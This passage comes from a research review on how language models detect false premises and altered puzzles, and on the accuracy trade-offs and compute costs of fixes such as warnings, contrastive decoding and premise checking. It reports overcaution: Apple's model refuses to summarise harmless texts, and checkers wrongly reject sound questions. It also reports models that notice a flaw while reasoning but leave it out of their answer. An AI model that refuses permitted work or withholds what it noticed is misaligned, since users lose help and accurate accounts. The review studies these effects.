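| Apple's on-device model | 30.9% | 0.7% | 1.98 | 1.49 |

Both thresholds are high, and a warning is meant to lower them. Lowering the threshold to zero in RPCBench, with d′ unchanged, would make the models catch about 90% of flawed requests but object to about 10% of ordinary ones, or roughly 450 instead of 24. A model that raises few false alarms before a warning can therefore still raise many after it.

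This calculation is only an illustration, because it pools eleven models and assumes that all flawed requests yield similar amounts of evidence, which they didn't. On the full benchmark, the models caught 77% of requests that depended on unavailable information but only 10% of those that left out a necessary detail. The value for Apple's model is even less certain, because its false-alarm rate is based on a single refusal.

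Seven of the models in RPCBench showed their reasoning, which gives more direct evidence that the models were holding back objections. In 6,625 of 31,172 replies to flawed requests, these seven identified a problem with the request while reasoning but didn't mention it in the answer. That was 27% of the replies in which they had noticed a problem. For requests that left out a necessary detail, the share was 73%.

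In one such reply, Qwen3.5-Plus had to recommend a bottle that holds a gallon of water but is compact enough for minimalist backpacking. It worked out that the water alone weighs more than 8 pounds and that no such bottle could be compact, then recommended a rigid gallon jug without mentioning the contradiction. A short notice might well have brought this objection into the answer. But a notice could also bring out objections to ordinary requests, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often models considered such objections and dropped them.

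Apple's model also shows that caution on one task does little to predict caution on another. It refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts (18.4%), while three other small models refused none. Apple's more permissive setting made no difference.

Pandey and colleagues tested a way to make the model more cautious. They asked each question five times and withheld the answer if the replies disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, confident inventions fell from 75% to 2.6%. On 103 factual questions, accuracy among the answers given rose from 43% to 83%, but the model answered only 28% of the questions, so the number of correct answers fell from about 44 to 24. This shows how much a model with few needless refusals can lose when someone pushes it toward caution, although the method isn't a warning and doesn't direct the model to the wording.

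### Current models and impossible engineering problems

The best evidence on current frontier models comes from two studies of engineering problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 matched pairs of problems, changing one value or assumption to make one problem in each pair physically impossible. Fourteen models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt didn't warn them about flaws, though the "cannot solve" option indicated that they could decline.

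Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. False alarms were rare for every model except gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 sound problems and 10 flawed ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. It had solved only 11 of 52 standard problems, so its false alarms fit the claim about weak models. But models that solved more problems didn't reliably reject more flawed ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate test problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

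When recent models failed to reject a flawed problem, they often stated the flaw anyway. In one problem, a gauge shows that the end of a beam moved down 2.84 mm, but the other data imply that it rose 3.49 mm. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge and reported the problem as solved. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 flawed problems between them, and in 11 of those replies they stated the flaw and answered a corrected version of the problem.

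Yang and Wang retested four models from one provider with a new prompt, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain any defect. Rejections of flawed problems rose significantly in three of the four models, but three also solved fewer of the sound problems. This is the closest available test of the third view on recent models, and it is evidence against the claim that they lose nothing. But it doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion, because Yang and Wang also asked the models to do more, and some of the lost solutions may be ordinary wrong answers.

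Yang and Wang's second study, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), corrected a weakness in the first. In the original pairs, the stated load or speed alone was almost enough to identify the impossible problems, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. In the new problems, it identified them no better than chance. The researchers set loads on beams and speeds of spinning disks at known distances above or below the point of failure. Sound and flawed problems came from the same generator but weren't matched pairs.

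| Without a warning | Flawed beams rejected | Flawed disks rejected | False alarms | Sound problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 | 38/38 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 | 37/38 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2/20 | 17/18 | 0/38 | 38/38 |
| Opus 5 | 1/20 | 9/18 | 0/38 | 38/38 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19/20 | 10/18 | 18/38 | 6/38 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra caught every flaw here without a false alarm, so a warning could not improve their results. The other seven models that Yang and Wang tested had no false alarms either. GPT-6-Luna appears to do very well on the flawed beams, but it rejected nearly half of the sound problems and could solve only six.

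Three models missed nearly all the impossible beams and so had much to gain from a push. Opus 4.8 rejected none of the 20, Opus 5 rejected one and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected two. In most of these misses, the model reported the beam as solved, though Gemini sometimes gave no answer. Some of the accepted beams had loads 10 to 30% above the limit, even though all three models could calculate that limit precisely when asked for it separately. Part of the problem was an unstated assumption about how the beam was supported, because most of the impossible beams become possible under a different assumption. When Yang and Wang stated the assumption, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20.

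They then wrote 80 new designs, half of them impossible, and asked the models only whether the stated load or speed could be reached. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, and Gemini, which received only the beams, rejected all 20 of its impossible ones. Neither model rejected a sound design, either in this test or when it had to give full answers under prompts that let it decline. With only 40 sound designs tested, Opus 5's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, the upper 95% limit.

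Opus 5 and Gemini made no errors on these designs, so routing by a direct question looks more practical than it did with Wagner's small models. However, the short question pointed them to the quantity that might be wrong. Someone with an altered puzzle usually doesn't know whether or where it was altered.

More general changes helped less consistently. New wording about when to decline, or a separate status for each answer, increased rejections on the original beams but not reliably on the new designs. GPT-6-Luna also had too many false alarms to meet the study's standard under all four full-answer prompts. So even among current models, a prompt that is harmless for one can be unsuitable for another.

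### Training models to recognise false premises

Mayne's claim about training is easier to check against published work. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to recognise false premises in questions about pictures. An automatic pipeline extracted a fact from each picture and wrote a question that assumed either that fact or a false replacement.

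The model first learned from example answers that analysed the premise. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct judgments, sound reasoning and using the required format. Another language model assessed the reasoning, and the reward for it was meant to discourage correct judgments reached by faulty reasoning.

The test contained sound questions as well as flawed ones, but the paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate. It gives three other figures, from which the rate can be recovered. Let A be overall accuracy, F the share of "false premise" verdicts that were right, and T the share of "true premise" verdicts that were right. The share of all questions that the model called false is then

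$$P = \frac{A - T}{F - T}$$

For the untrained model, A = 75.9%, F = 84.0% and T = 70.9%, so P ≈ 38%. About 32% of all questions were flawed ones that the model caught, and 6% were sound ones that it rejected. These figures imply that half of the questions were flawed, so the hit rate was about 64% and the false-alarm rate about 12%. The same calculation works for the other models.

| Calculated from the published scores | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Threshold c |
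|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 32% | 7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 50% | 19% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 54% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 64% | 12% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 70% | 11% | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Training raised the hit rate by about six points without raising the false-alarm rate, a modest improvement in discrimination. LLaVA-OneVision had the fewest false alarms in this test but missed two thirds of the flawed questions, so its low false-alarm rate mostly reflects a high threshold for flagging a question.

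The result supports only part of Mayne's claim. The training and test questions came from the same pipeline, so the model may have learned what that pipeline's false premises look like. The scores cover only its verdicts on premises. Li, Fang and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model still answered questions with sound premises as well as before, or whether it got worse at unrelated image tasks.

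## When background knowledge should win over the text

Every accuracy score depends on a decision about which answer is right, and researchers who disagree about overcorrection often disagree about that decision first. Suppose a passage says that Lyon is the capital of France, and a model has to name the capital. "Lyon" is correct if the test measures whether the model follows the passage, but wrong if it measures whether the model gives true answers.

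On NQ-SWAP, a model is marked correct when it gives the false answer from the edited passage. Jiang and colleagues edited passages in the same way for their resistance cases, where the text is wrong and the model's prior is right, but there the model has to give the original answer. In a test of factual accuracy, CAD's 28-point gain on NQ-SWAP would therefore count as 28 more false answers per hundred questions.

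Following the text and relying on background knowledge are each right in some situations. A tenant who asks what a lease requires wants the terms in the lease, however unusual they are. A person who asks a search assistant for the capital of France wants to hear "Paris", even if the assistant has found a web page that gets it wrong. Jiang and colleagues object that CAD and its successors treat every question like the tenant's.

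### False passages against correct memories

The comparison of June 2026 included 400 resistance cases for each model, all about facts that the model could reliably recall. In one of them, all four base models answered "Paris" without the Lyon passage and "Lyon" with it, under ordinary decoding as well as CAD, COIECD, AdaCAD and CoCoA. Another passage described John Adams as the first president of the United States, from 1789 to 1797. Those are George Washington's dates, but the models changed their answer from Washington to Adams.

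| Resistance cases, exact match (%) | No passage | Ordinary decoding | CAD, α = 1 | AdaCAD | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 91.50 | 4.50 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 33.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.75 | 5.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 22.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 15.75 |
| Llama2-13B | 94.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 17.00 |

COIECD and CoCoA scored no higher than AdaCAD on any of the four models, so every contrastive method before ARR stayed below 3.5%. But nearly all of the loss came from adding the false passage, which lowered the models' scores by 66 to 93 points under ordinary decoding. CAD then lowered them by at most five more. Very little of the loss therefore counts as overcorrection, though CAD could hardly have done more harm with so few correct answers left.

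Part of Llama3-8B's loss probably comes from how it worded its answers. Its exact-match score fell from 91% to 64.75% even when the passage was correct, presumably because the model added words around the right answer. A similar effect could account for about 26 of the 87 points it lost with false passages. The other three models scored at least about as well with a correct passage as without one, so the false content probably caused their losses.

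ARR, which can move back toward the prior, recovered about a third of the lost points for Llama3-8B and a sixth for Llama2-13B. A fixed mixture can recover more if it leans heavily on the prior, but it then does poorly on correction cases, where the model needs the text. With τ = 0.25, Llama3-8B got 71% of the resistance cases right but only 10.5% of the correction cases. The milder mixture with τ = 0.75, which had already trailed ARR on correction cases, also did worse than ARR on resistance cases for all four models. But ARR still answered at least two thirds of the questions wrong.

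### How the wording of the task changes which source wins

The models in that comparison are small and fairly old, but newer ones also follow a false document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each question came after a single sentence stating a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98% of the time.

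Jeripity Venkata wanted to explain why earlier studies seemed to contradict each other. In one, models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time, whereas in another they followed it about 96% of the time. He argues that researchers had compared three different situations:

- If the model sees only a document, the quality of the document matters most. A crude replacement of one name can leave a passage that doesn't make sense, while a fluent false passage gives the model no such clue.
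- If the model has already committed to its own answer, what matters most is how well it knows the fact.
- If the task tells the model which source to use, that instruction outweighs everything else.

He tested the effect of a commitment in conversations where the model first answered the question and then saw a "new source" that disagreed. Claude now followed the false sentence in 85% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 84%. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, the shares fell to 72% and 71%. Just telling these two models what they had answered before had much less effect, or none. He didn't vary the quality of the documents himself, so his account of its effect rests on comparing other people's studies.

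To test the effect of the task, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 100 questions with two instructions. One told them to answer "based ONLY on the following document". The other told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. With the first instruction, all five models followed the false sentence in every reply that matched either possible answer. With the second, he reports that they followed it in between 6% and 71% of such replies.

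Those percentages exclude replies that matched neither the document nor the model's trained answer. Readers can recover the full counts from his breakdown by how well known the subjects are.

| Told to use own knowledge (100 questions) | Followed the document | Kept the trained answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
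| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The instruction stopped the first three models from repeating the document but was less successful at getting them to state what they knew. Gemini kept its trained answer on fewer than half of the questions. Keeping the trained answer isn't always right either, because without any document the models answered only 40 to 62% of the full set of questions correctly. The warning about errors may also have contributed to the change by giving the models a reason to distrust the document, in addition to a different task.

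Models are worse at ignoring a passage that contradicts their beliefs when the passage is plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with passages that agreed with their beliefs, contradicted them plausibly, or contradicted them absurdly. If a model believed that a boulder carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage would attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party. When the task was to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with absurd ones and 33.7% with plausible ones.

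The drop to 33.7% may overstate how often the model became wrong. Sun and colleagues count the model's earlier answer as correct, but they took the plausible contradictions from collections of questions with two or more acceptable answers. A model that switched answers didn't follow the instruction, but its new answer may still have been defensible.

GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error of relying too little on the text. When the task was to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with background knowledge. A fix that always pushes the model toward the text would help with this error but could worsen its overreliance on the text in the other task.

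Repeating the passage in the prompt, which requires no access to the model's probabilities, may be an exception. Sun and colleagues found that it improved answers when the passage was supposed to override the model's own knowledge. They warn in their abstract that it harms tasks that require that knowledge, but they describe little such harm in their detailed results.

The disagreement over what is right also affects grading. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mark replies against a reference answer and compared its verdicts with human ones on 50 examples. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people and 0.90 between people. One passage claimed that toothache can be treated at home with remedies including sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes". A model repeated the passage, including the remedies, and GPT-4o marked the reply as incorrect because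 the advice was dangerous.

GPT-4o was wrong by the rules of that test, but few people would want an assistant to pass on the advice about motor oil without comment. A grader that judges this way will also underrate any fix that makes models more faithful to false passages.

### Text that has nothing to do with the question

Jeripity Venkata makes a stronger claim, that any text suppresses what a model knows. He imagines a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* but is then given an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. He writes that models disregard their trained answer in over 60% of such cases, across six models and three domains of knowledge. He cites *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024), whose results are narrower.

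The 60% figure in that paper refers to scientific knowledge and isn't specific to irrelevant text. The irrelevant passages also had some connection to the questions. A question about someone's occupation, for instance, came with passages about other occupations, so a model had some reason to look for the answer there. Many models chose "unknown", one of the multiple-choice options, even though Cheng and colleagues had checked that the models knew the answer.

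| "Unknown" with irrelevant passages (%) | Told to combine both sources | Told to state its own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 80.6 | 4.6 |

These figures come from questions about single facts. The effect is real, but it was very small in o1 and nearly disappeared when the instruction was firmer. The models also did better with irrelevant passages than with contradicting ones. These results suggest that many models of 2024 answered as if a supplied passage were the only permitted source unless the prompt clearly said otherwise. They don't support the idea that unrelated text makes models unable to recall most of what they learned in training.

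A relevant but incomplete passage can have the same effect. In an example from the paper, the model reads that a fictional Z-man was born on Earth and is asked what shape his home planet is. To answer, it has to add that the Earth is round. On questions of this type about invented organisms, Llama-3.1-70B chose "unknown" 24% of the time without any text and 63% of the time with the helpful passage. A firmer instruction to use its own knowledge brought the share back to 24%. The text and the model's knowledge don't conflict here, but the question requires both, so an instruction to rely on the text alone would make it impossible to answer.

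### When there is no passage: deliberate change or typing error

An altered puzzle can't contradict any fact about the world, but its wording may still differ from what the user meant. An odd phrase can be a deliberate change or a mistake, and a model that answers the literal wording will fail the user who made a mistake.

The question about the two cars is a good example because, in the original Chinese, the two versions differ by a single character, 向 ("toward") in one and 背 ("away from") in the other. Both versions ask how many hours the cars will need to meet, which is a strange question if the cars are driving apart. A reader who knows nothing about the benchmark could reasonably suspect a mistake.

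Yan and colleagues used the literal-reading instruction to answer the objection that their models were correcting typos. Even when the instruction guaranteed that the question was correct, accuracy on altered questions was about 47 points below accuracy on the originals, compared with 52 points without the instruction. If the models had mainly been correcting supposed typos, the guarantee should have narrowed the gap much more.

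Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They showed models the original problem and its solution as an example before asking the altered one. A model that has just seen the familiar version has good reason to think the difference is intentional. Across nine leading models, the example raised accuracy on altered questions by only about 5 points on average, or 12.5 when combined with the guarantee. With both, the best model, o1, got only 49% right.

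This is a good answer to the claim that the models understood the altered questions and chose to repair them, but it doesn't settle what a model should do without a guarantee, which is the usual situation. Yan and colleagues evidently saw the difficulty, since they deliberately included only a few problems that, for example, give the price of pears and then ask for the price of apples, because a reader could take these for typos. They also conclude that future models should overcome recitation without depending on users' clarifications or "being too harsh on typos".

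For the two cars, a model could follow one of three policies.

| Policy | Reply | If the user meant "away" | If the user meant "toward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer literally | "They never meet." | right | wrong question answered |
| Answer the likely intention | "About 2.3 hours." | wrong question answered | right |
| Answer one and flag the other | "They never meet. If you meant toward each other, about 2.3 hours." | right, with an extra sentence | right, with an extra sentence |

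Users are more likely to notice when a model wrongly takes a prompt literally than when it wrongly corrects one. If a user made a slip and the model answers "They never meet, because they are driving apart", the user will probably see what went wrong and correct the question. But if the user changed the puzzle on purpose, the answer "About 2.3 hours" gives no sign that the model answered a different question, unless the reply shows its working. So if a model gives only one answer, the literal one with its reason is usually safer, at least when the literal question makes sense. In the question about the price of apples, a model that reads the prompt literally can only reply that the information is missing, so guessing that the user meant pears may be more helpful.

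Flagging costs the user a little time, so it is worthwhile only if there is real doubt. Let *q* be the probability that the odd wording is deliberate, *L* the cost of answering the wrong question, and *c* the cost of reading the extra sentence. A literal answer then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L*, an answer to the likely intention costs *qL*, and flagging always costs *c*. Flagging is therefore the cheapest policy when

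$$c < L \times \min(q,\, 1-q)$$

If answering the wrong question is ten times as bad as reading an extra sentence, a model should flag a possible mistake in the prompt whenever *q*, the probability that the user meant the prompt literally, is between 10% and 90%. This range assumes that wrongly correcting the prompt is as bad as wrongly taking it literally. If a silent correction does more harm, because the user is less likely to notice it, the model should also flag at lower values of *q*.

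The calculation assumes that the model has noticed the odd wording, but in cases of prior override it often hasn't. A model that reads "away" as "toward" has nothing to flag. Telling the model to flag every possible misreading wouldn't solve this, because it would then add needless remarks to ordinary questions. Asked about cars approaching each other, for example, it might add what would happen if they were driving apart.

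Nobody seems to have scored these three policies against each other on altered puzzles. The nearest measurement is another task from Sun and colleagues, in which models received two passages with conflicting answers and had to report both. The models often failed to do so. With plausible contradictions, the six models scored between 41 and 61 on F1, which penalises both missing and superfluous answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7, slightly below the much smaller OLMo2-13B at 60.9. The prompt didn't tell the models which source to prefer, so an explicit request to mention both answers might have helped.

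## How often inputs are altered, and what the fixes cost to run

A developer who applies a fix to every input usually doesn't know which inputs are altered. If few are altered, a small loss on the rest can outweigh a large gain on those few. The fix also takes time and memory on every input, including those where it changes nothing.

### The break-even share

Let *p* be the share of altered inputs, *g* the points of accuracy that a fix gains on them, and *l* the points it loses on ordinary inputs. Overall accuracy then changes by

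$$p\,g-(1-p)\,l$$

which is positive only if

$$p>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even share. For example, the literal-reading instruction raised GPT-4.5's score by 10.6 points on altered puzzles and lowered it by 1.9 on ordinary ones, so the instruction raises the overall score if more than 1.9 ÷ (10.6 + 1.9) ≈ 15% of the puzzles are altered. The same calculation works for any fix with scores on both kinds of input.

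| | Gain on altered inputs | Loss on ordinary inputs | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal-reading instruction, Gemini 2.0 Pro | 11.0 | 37.5 | 77% |
| Literal-reading instruction, average of all models | 5.1 | 3.2 | 39% |
| Literal-reading instruction, GPT-4.5 | 10.6 | 1.9 | 15% |
| CAD, Llama3-70B | 28.0 | 24.2 | 46% |
| AdaCAD, Llama3-70B | 11.2 | 1.8 | 14% |

OpenAI's o1 has no break-even share. Its accuracy on ordinary puzzles rose by 0.13 points, or one answer in 790, so the instruction helps however rare altered puzzles are. MiniMax-Text-01 got worse on both kinds of puzzle, so the instruction makes it less accurate whatever the share of altered puzzles. Hunyuan Turbo-S gained half a point on ordinary puzzles and lost two on altered ones, so it benefits only if fewer than about 20% of puzzles are altered, though changes this small could easily be noise.

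If 10% of puzzles were altered, the instruction would raise overall accuracy in 11 of the 25 rows that Yan and colleagues report. If only 1% were altered, it would raise overall accuracy only in the six rows where accuracy on ordinary puzzles didn't fall.

The best choice among CAD, AdaCAD and ordinary decoding depends on how often passages conflict with the model's prior. CAD gains 16.8 points more than AdaCAD on conflicting passages but loses 22.4 more on the others, so it beats AdaCAD only if more than 57% of passages conflict. AdaCAD is best between 14% and 57%, and ordinary decoding is best below 14%.

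The lower limit is uncertain because it depends on a difference of nine answers, which is AdaCAD's 1.8-point loss on the 500 non-conflicting questions that Wang and colleagues used. A loss of four answers would have put the break-even share at about 7%, and a loss of fourteen would have put it at 20%.

All of these figures treat one lost answer as exactly cancelling one repaired answer. If spoiling an ordinary answer is *k* times as bad as repairing an altered one is good, the condition becomes

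$$p>\frac{k\,l}{g+k\,l}$$

GPT-4.5's break-even share rises from 15% to 35% with *k* = 3 and falls to about 6% with *k* = 1/3. A high *k* suits a homework helper whose users nearly always ask standard questions and would stop trusting it if it made trivial objections. A low *k* suits medical questions, where leaving a dangerous belief uncorrected may be much worse than making an unnecessary correction.

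### What premise checking does to sound questions

The broadest test of this trade-off dates from August 2026. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared methods for catching false premises. They ran each method on sound questions as well, using four benchmarks:

- (QA)² contains real search queries.
- CREPE contains the "Explain Like I'm Five" questions that Wagner also used.
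- Syn-QA² contains artificial questions built from a database of facts, such as the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.
- Cancer-Myth contains questions that a language model wrote from common myths about cancer and physicians checked.

The simplest method asks the model to answer. Self-Dual-Critique adds an instruction to look for errors first. FP Identification uses a separate call to check whether the question contains a false assumption. Other methods extract each assumption, check it, and answer according to the results. GEPA, an automatic optimiser, rewrites the prompt to do well either on flawed questions alone or on both flawed and sound ones. Further methods fine-tune the model or switch off parts of it.

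Gemini-3-Flash graded the replies from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the reply clearly corrects the false assumption in a flawed question, or answers a sound question without casting doubt on it. The averages below are calculated from the published grade distributions for Gemini-3-Flash on Cancer-Myth without supporting passages. Each break-even share compares a method with simply answering.

| | Flawed questions | Sound questions | Break-even share |
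|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 2.19 | 5.00 | – |
| GEPA, tuned on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 12% |
| GEPA, tuned on flawed questions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 47% |
| Extract and check assumptions | 3.30 | 3.87 | 50% |
| Self-Dual-Critique | 3.16 | 3.90 | 53% |
| FP Identification | 4.70 | 1.21 | 60% |

With FP Identification, 94 of the 100 sound questions received the lowest grade, partly because of the method's second prompt. Once the model has answered that a question contains a false assumption, this prompt states that there is at least one and asks for an explanation, so after a mistaken "yes" the model has to invent an error. When Gemini could search the web, the same method cast doubt on only one sound question, but it fully corrected only 28 of the 100 flawed ones, about as many as without any fix.

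Across the benchmarks and five model families, methods that did better on flawed questions generally did worse on sound ones. The two GEPA prompts suggest that the choice of tuning examples matters a lot. The prompt tuned only on flawed questions got almost perfect results on them but nearly halved the grade on sound ones. Including sound questions in the tuning removed most of that harm, but also most of the benefit.

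Fine-tuning provides a more extreme case. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its sound questions, so the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on flawed questions about cancer and took the sound questions from a general science collection. The model then rejected every sound question about cancer, probably because every cancer question in its training had been flawed. When both kinds of training question came from CREPE, the model answered 92% of the sound questions normally but caught fewer false assumptions than before training.

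The study's grades measure needless objections, which is narrower than the "General QA Performance" in its title. A reply to a sound question gets a 5 if it answers directly, even if the answer is wrong, so the grades miss any ordinary errors that a method adds or prevents. Three human annotators confirmed that the grader was a reasonable substitute for people on the other benchmarks, but they didn't check Cancer-Myth because it requires medical expertise.

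### Why the checker rejects true assumptions

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen blame the fact-checking step, which rejects whatever it can't verify. They tested this step separately on assumptions they knew to be true or false. Here, the hit rate is the share of false assumptions rejected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true ones rejected. The last two columns use the formulas from the first section.

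| Without passages | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, Cancer-Myth | 93% | 67% | 1.03 | −0.96 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, Syn-QA² | 92% | 26% | 2.07 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3-8B, Cancer-Myth | 97% | 78% | 1.12 | −1.32 |
| Llama-3-8B, Syn-QA² | 96% | 77% | 1.00 | −1.25 |

The checkers can tell true from false to some extent, but they reject far too often. One likely reason is that the prompt allows only "true" or "false", so a checker has no way to mark a claim as uncertain. In one sound question, a man writes that his pregnant wife's oncologist strongly recommended ending the pregnancy, and he asks about surrogacy agencies. Whether that recommendation was right depends on her case, so no encyclopedia article can confirm it.

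Evidence helped only when it was well chosen. On Syn-QA², Llama accepted 68 of 300 true assumptions. That number rose to 133 when it was given four retrieved passages, but fell to 38 when it was given every available passage. Web search hardly changed Gemini's results in either test.

Questions with more assumptions are also more likely to be wrongly flagged, because the method treats a question as flawed if even one assumption is rejected. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true assumptions and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 14% of sound questions with three assumptions. At Gemini's rate of 26%, it would wrongly flag about 59%.

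Fact-checking can't be the only weak step, however. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini's checker caught 93 of 100 false assumptions when the researchers supplied them, but the complete method fully corrected only 57 of 100 flawed questions, probably because it failed to extract many of the false assumptions. The complete method also harmed sound questions less than would be expected from the checker's 67%, with about a third receiving one of the two lowest grades.

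### How common false premises are

To estimate how often real questions contain false assumptions, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found them in about 13%. At that rate, they conclude, just answering is the best method overall and FP Identification is the worst.

The first conclusion looks close on Cancer-Myth. The GEPA prompt tuned on both kinds of question has a break-even share that is also about 13%, averaged over Gemini's four evidence settings, so the result is a tie. The researchers note that false assumptions are probably more common in medical questions. If so, this prompt would be the better choice for the questions in the test. But on CREPE, the prompt tuned in the same way has a break-even share of about 31%, averaged over the same four settings.

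The 13% is a rough estimate. A sample of 100 gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 21%, and the annotators disagreed on 15 questions, more than they labelled as flawed. They also discarded questions they lacked the expertise to judge, and false assumptions may be more common in those. Earlier estimates vary with the source of the questions and the definition used.

| Source of the questions | Share with a false or unverifiable premise |
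|---|---|
| "Explain Like I'm Five", counting partly false premises | 25% |
| The same forum, not counting partly false premises | 10% |
| WildChat | 13% |
| Natural Questions, premises that the linked article doesn't support | about 11% |
| Natural Questions, premises that are actually false | under 5% |

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the first figure. It also reports the second, which comes from other researchers, and the last. Its annotators judged each question with the help of the most upvoted reply. People ask that forum to explain things they don't understand, so it probably attracts more misconceptions than a typical chatbot does. *CREPE* suggests that Natural Questions has so few misconceptions because its creators filtered the queries heavily.

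Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, estimated that about 21% of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions rest on an unverifiable premise. Unanswerable questions make up 51% of the collection, so the share of all questions is 0.21 × 0.51 ≈ 11%. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen cite the 21% as if it applied to the whole collection. Kim and colleagues looked for support in only one Wikipedia article per question, so some of the premises they counted as unverifiable may be true.

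Objections are less useful when flawed questions are this rare. In Wagner's test of premise checking, half of the questions were flawed, and 56% of Llama-3.1-8B's objections concerned a false premise. If only 13% of the questions were flawed and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, that share would fall to 16%. When a probe chose which questions to check, the share was 75%, and it would fall to 31%.

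All of these estimates concern false beliefs about the world, not familiar puzzles with a changed detail. Nobody seems to have counted how often people send altered puzzles, but they are surely much rarer. Suppose one question in a thousand is altered and a fix gains 11 points on those, as the literal-reading instruction did for o1. The fix would do more harm than good if it spoiled more than about one ordinary answer in 9,000.

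The share of conflicting passages is harder to estimate because it depends on the system. A search assistant that supplements an old model with today's news will retrieve many, while one that uses encyclopedia articles on well-known subjects will retrieve few. Someone who deliberately changes a puzzle can turn on a fix for that question alone, so the share of altered inputs is 100% and only the gain matters.

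### Reading a prompt and generating an answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. It first reads the whole prompt in one pass and stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token. As it generates the answer, it uses these stored results, known as the KV cache, to avoid reading the prompt again. *MAPLE* (2025) gives the approximate cost of each layer as

$$\underbrace{n^2 d}_{\text{reading the prompt}}+\underbrace{T\,(n\,d+d^2)}_{\text{generating the answer}}$$

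for a prompt of *n* tokens, an answer of *T* tokens and a model of width *d*. The model pays the first term once and the second for every token it writes. The generating phase is often slower than this arithmetic suggests, because the hardware has to fetch the stored results again for each new token. *SPHERICAL KV* (2026) identifies this traffic, rather than the calculation itself, as the usual limit with long prompts.

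A warning or literal-reading instruction adds a few dozen tokens to the prompt, which take almost no extra compute to process. If it makes the model reason for longer, the extra compute can be substantial. *SeKV* (2026) measured 25 to 29 milliseconds per generated token for the model's own work on one A100 processor. At that speed, 500 extra tokens of reasoning take about 13 seconds.

No one seems to have published token counts for the literal-reading instruction, so its effect on the length of answers is unknown. *DoubtLess* (2026) tested the opposite instruction, a prompt asking for concise reasoning, and found that this one request reduced the average time per problem by 12%, from 156.2 to 137.5 seconds, although the test used only 14 problems.

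Reading the prompt becomes slow when it includes a very long document. *FastKV* (2025) timed LLaMA-3.1-8B generating 256 tokens after inputs of different lengths, and at 128,000 tokens reading took most of the time. Repeating such a document in the prompt, as some fixes do, would quadruple the part of the reading computation that grows with the square of the prompt's length. Repeating a short puzzle adds very little computation.

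### Two runs for every word

Because CAD runs the model twice for every token, the extra computation grows with the length of the answer, even if the prompt is short. *CoCoLex* (2025) tested CAD on two sets of legal texts, where it took 1.71 to 1.75 times as long per generated token as ordinary decoding. AdaCAD, which calculates the strength at each step, took 1.72 to 1.77 times as long, so that calculation added almost no time.

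The time may stay below double because the second run has no document to process. The same omission saves memory. According to *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), the size of a cache in bytes is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

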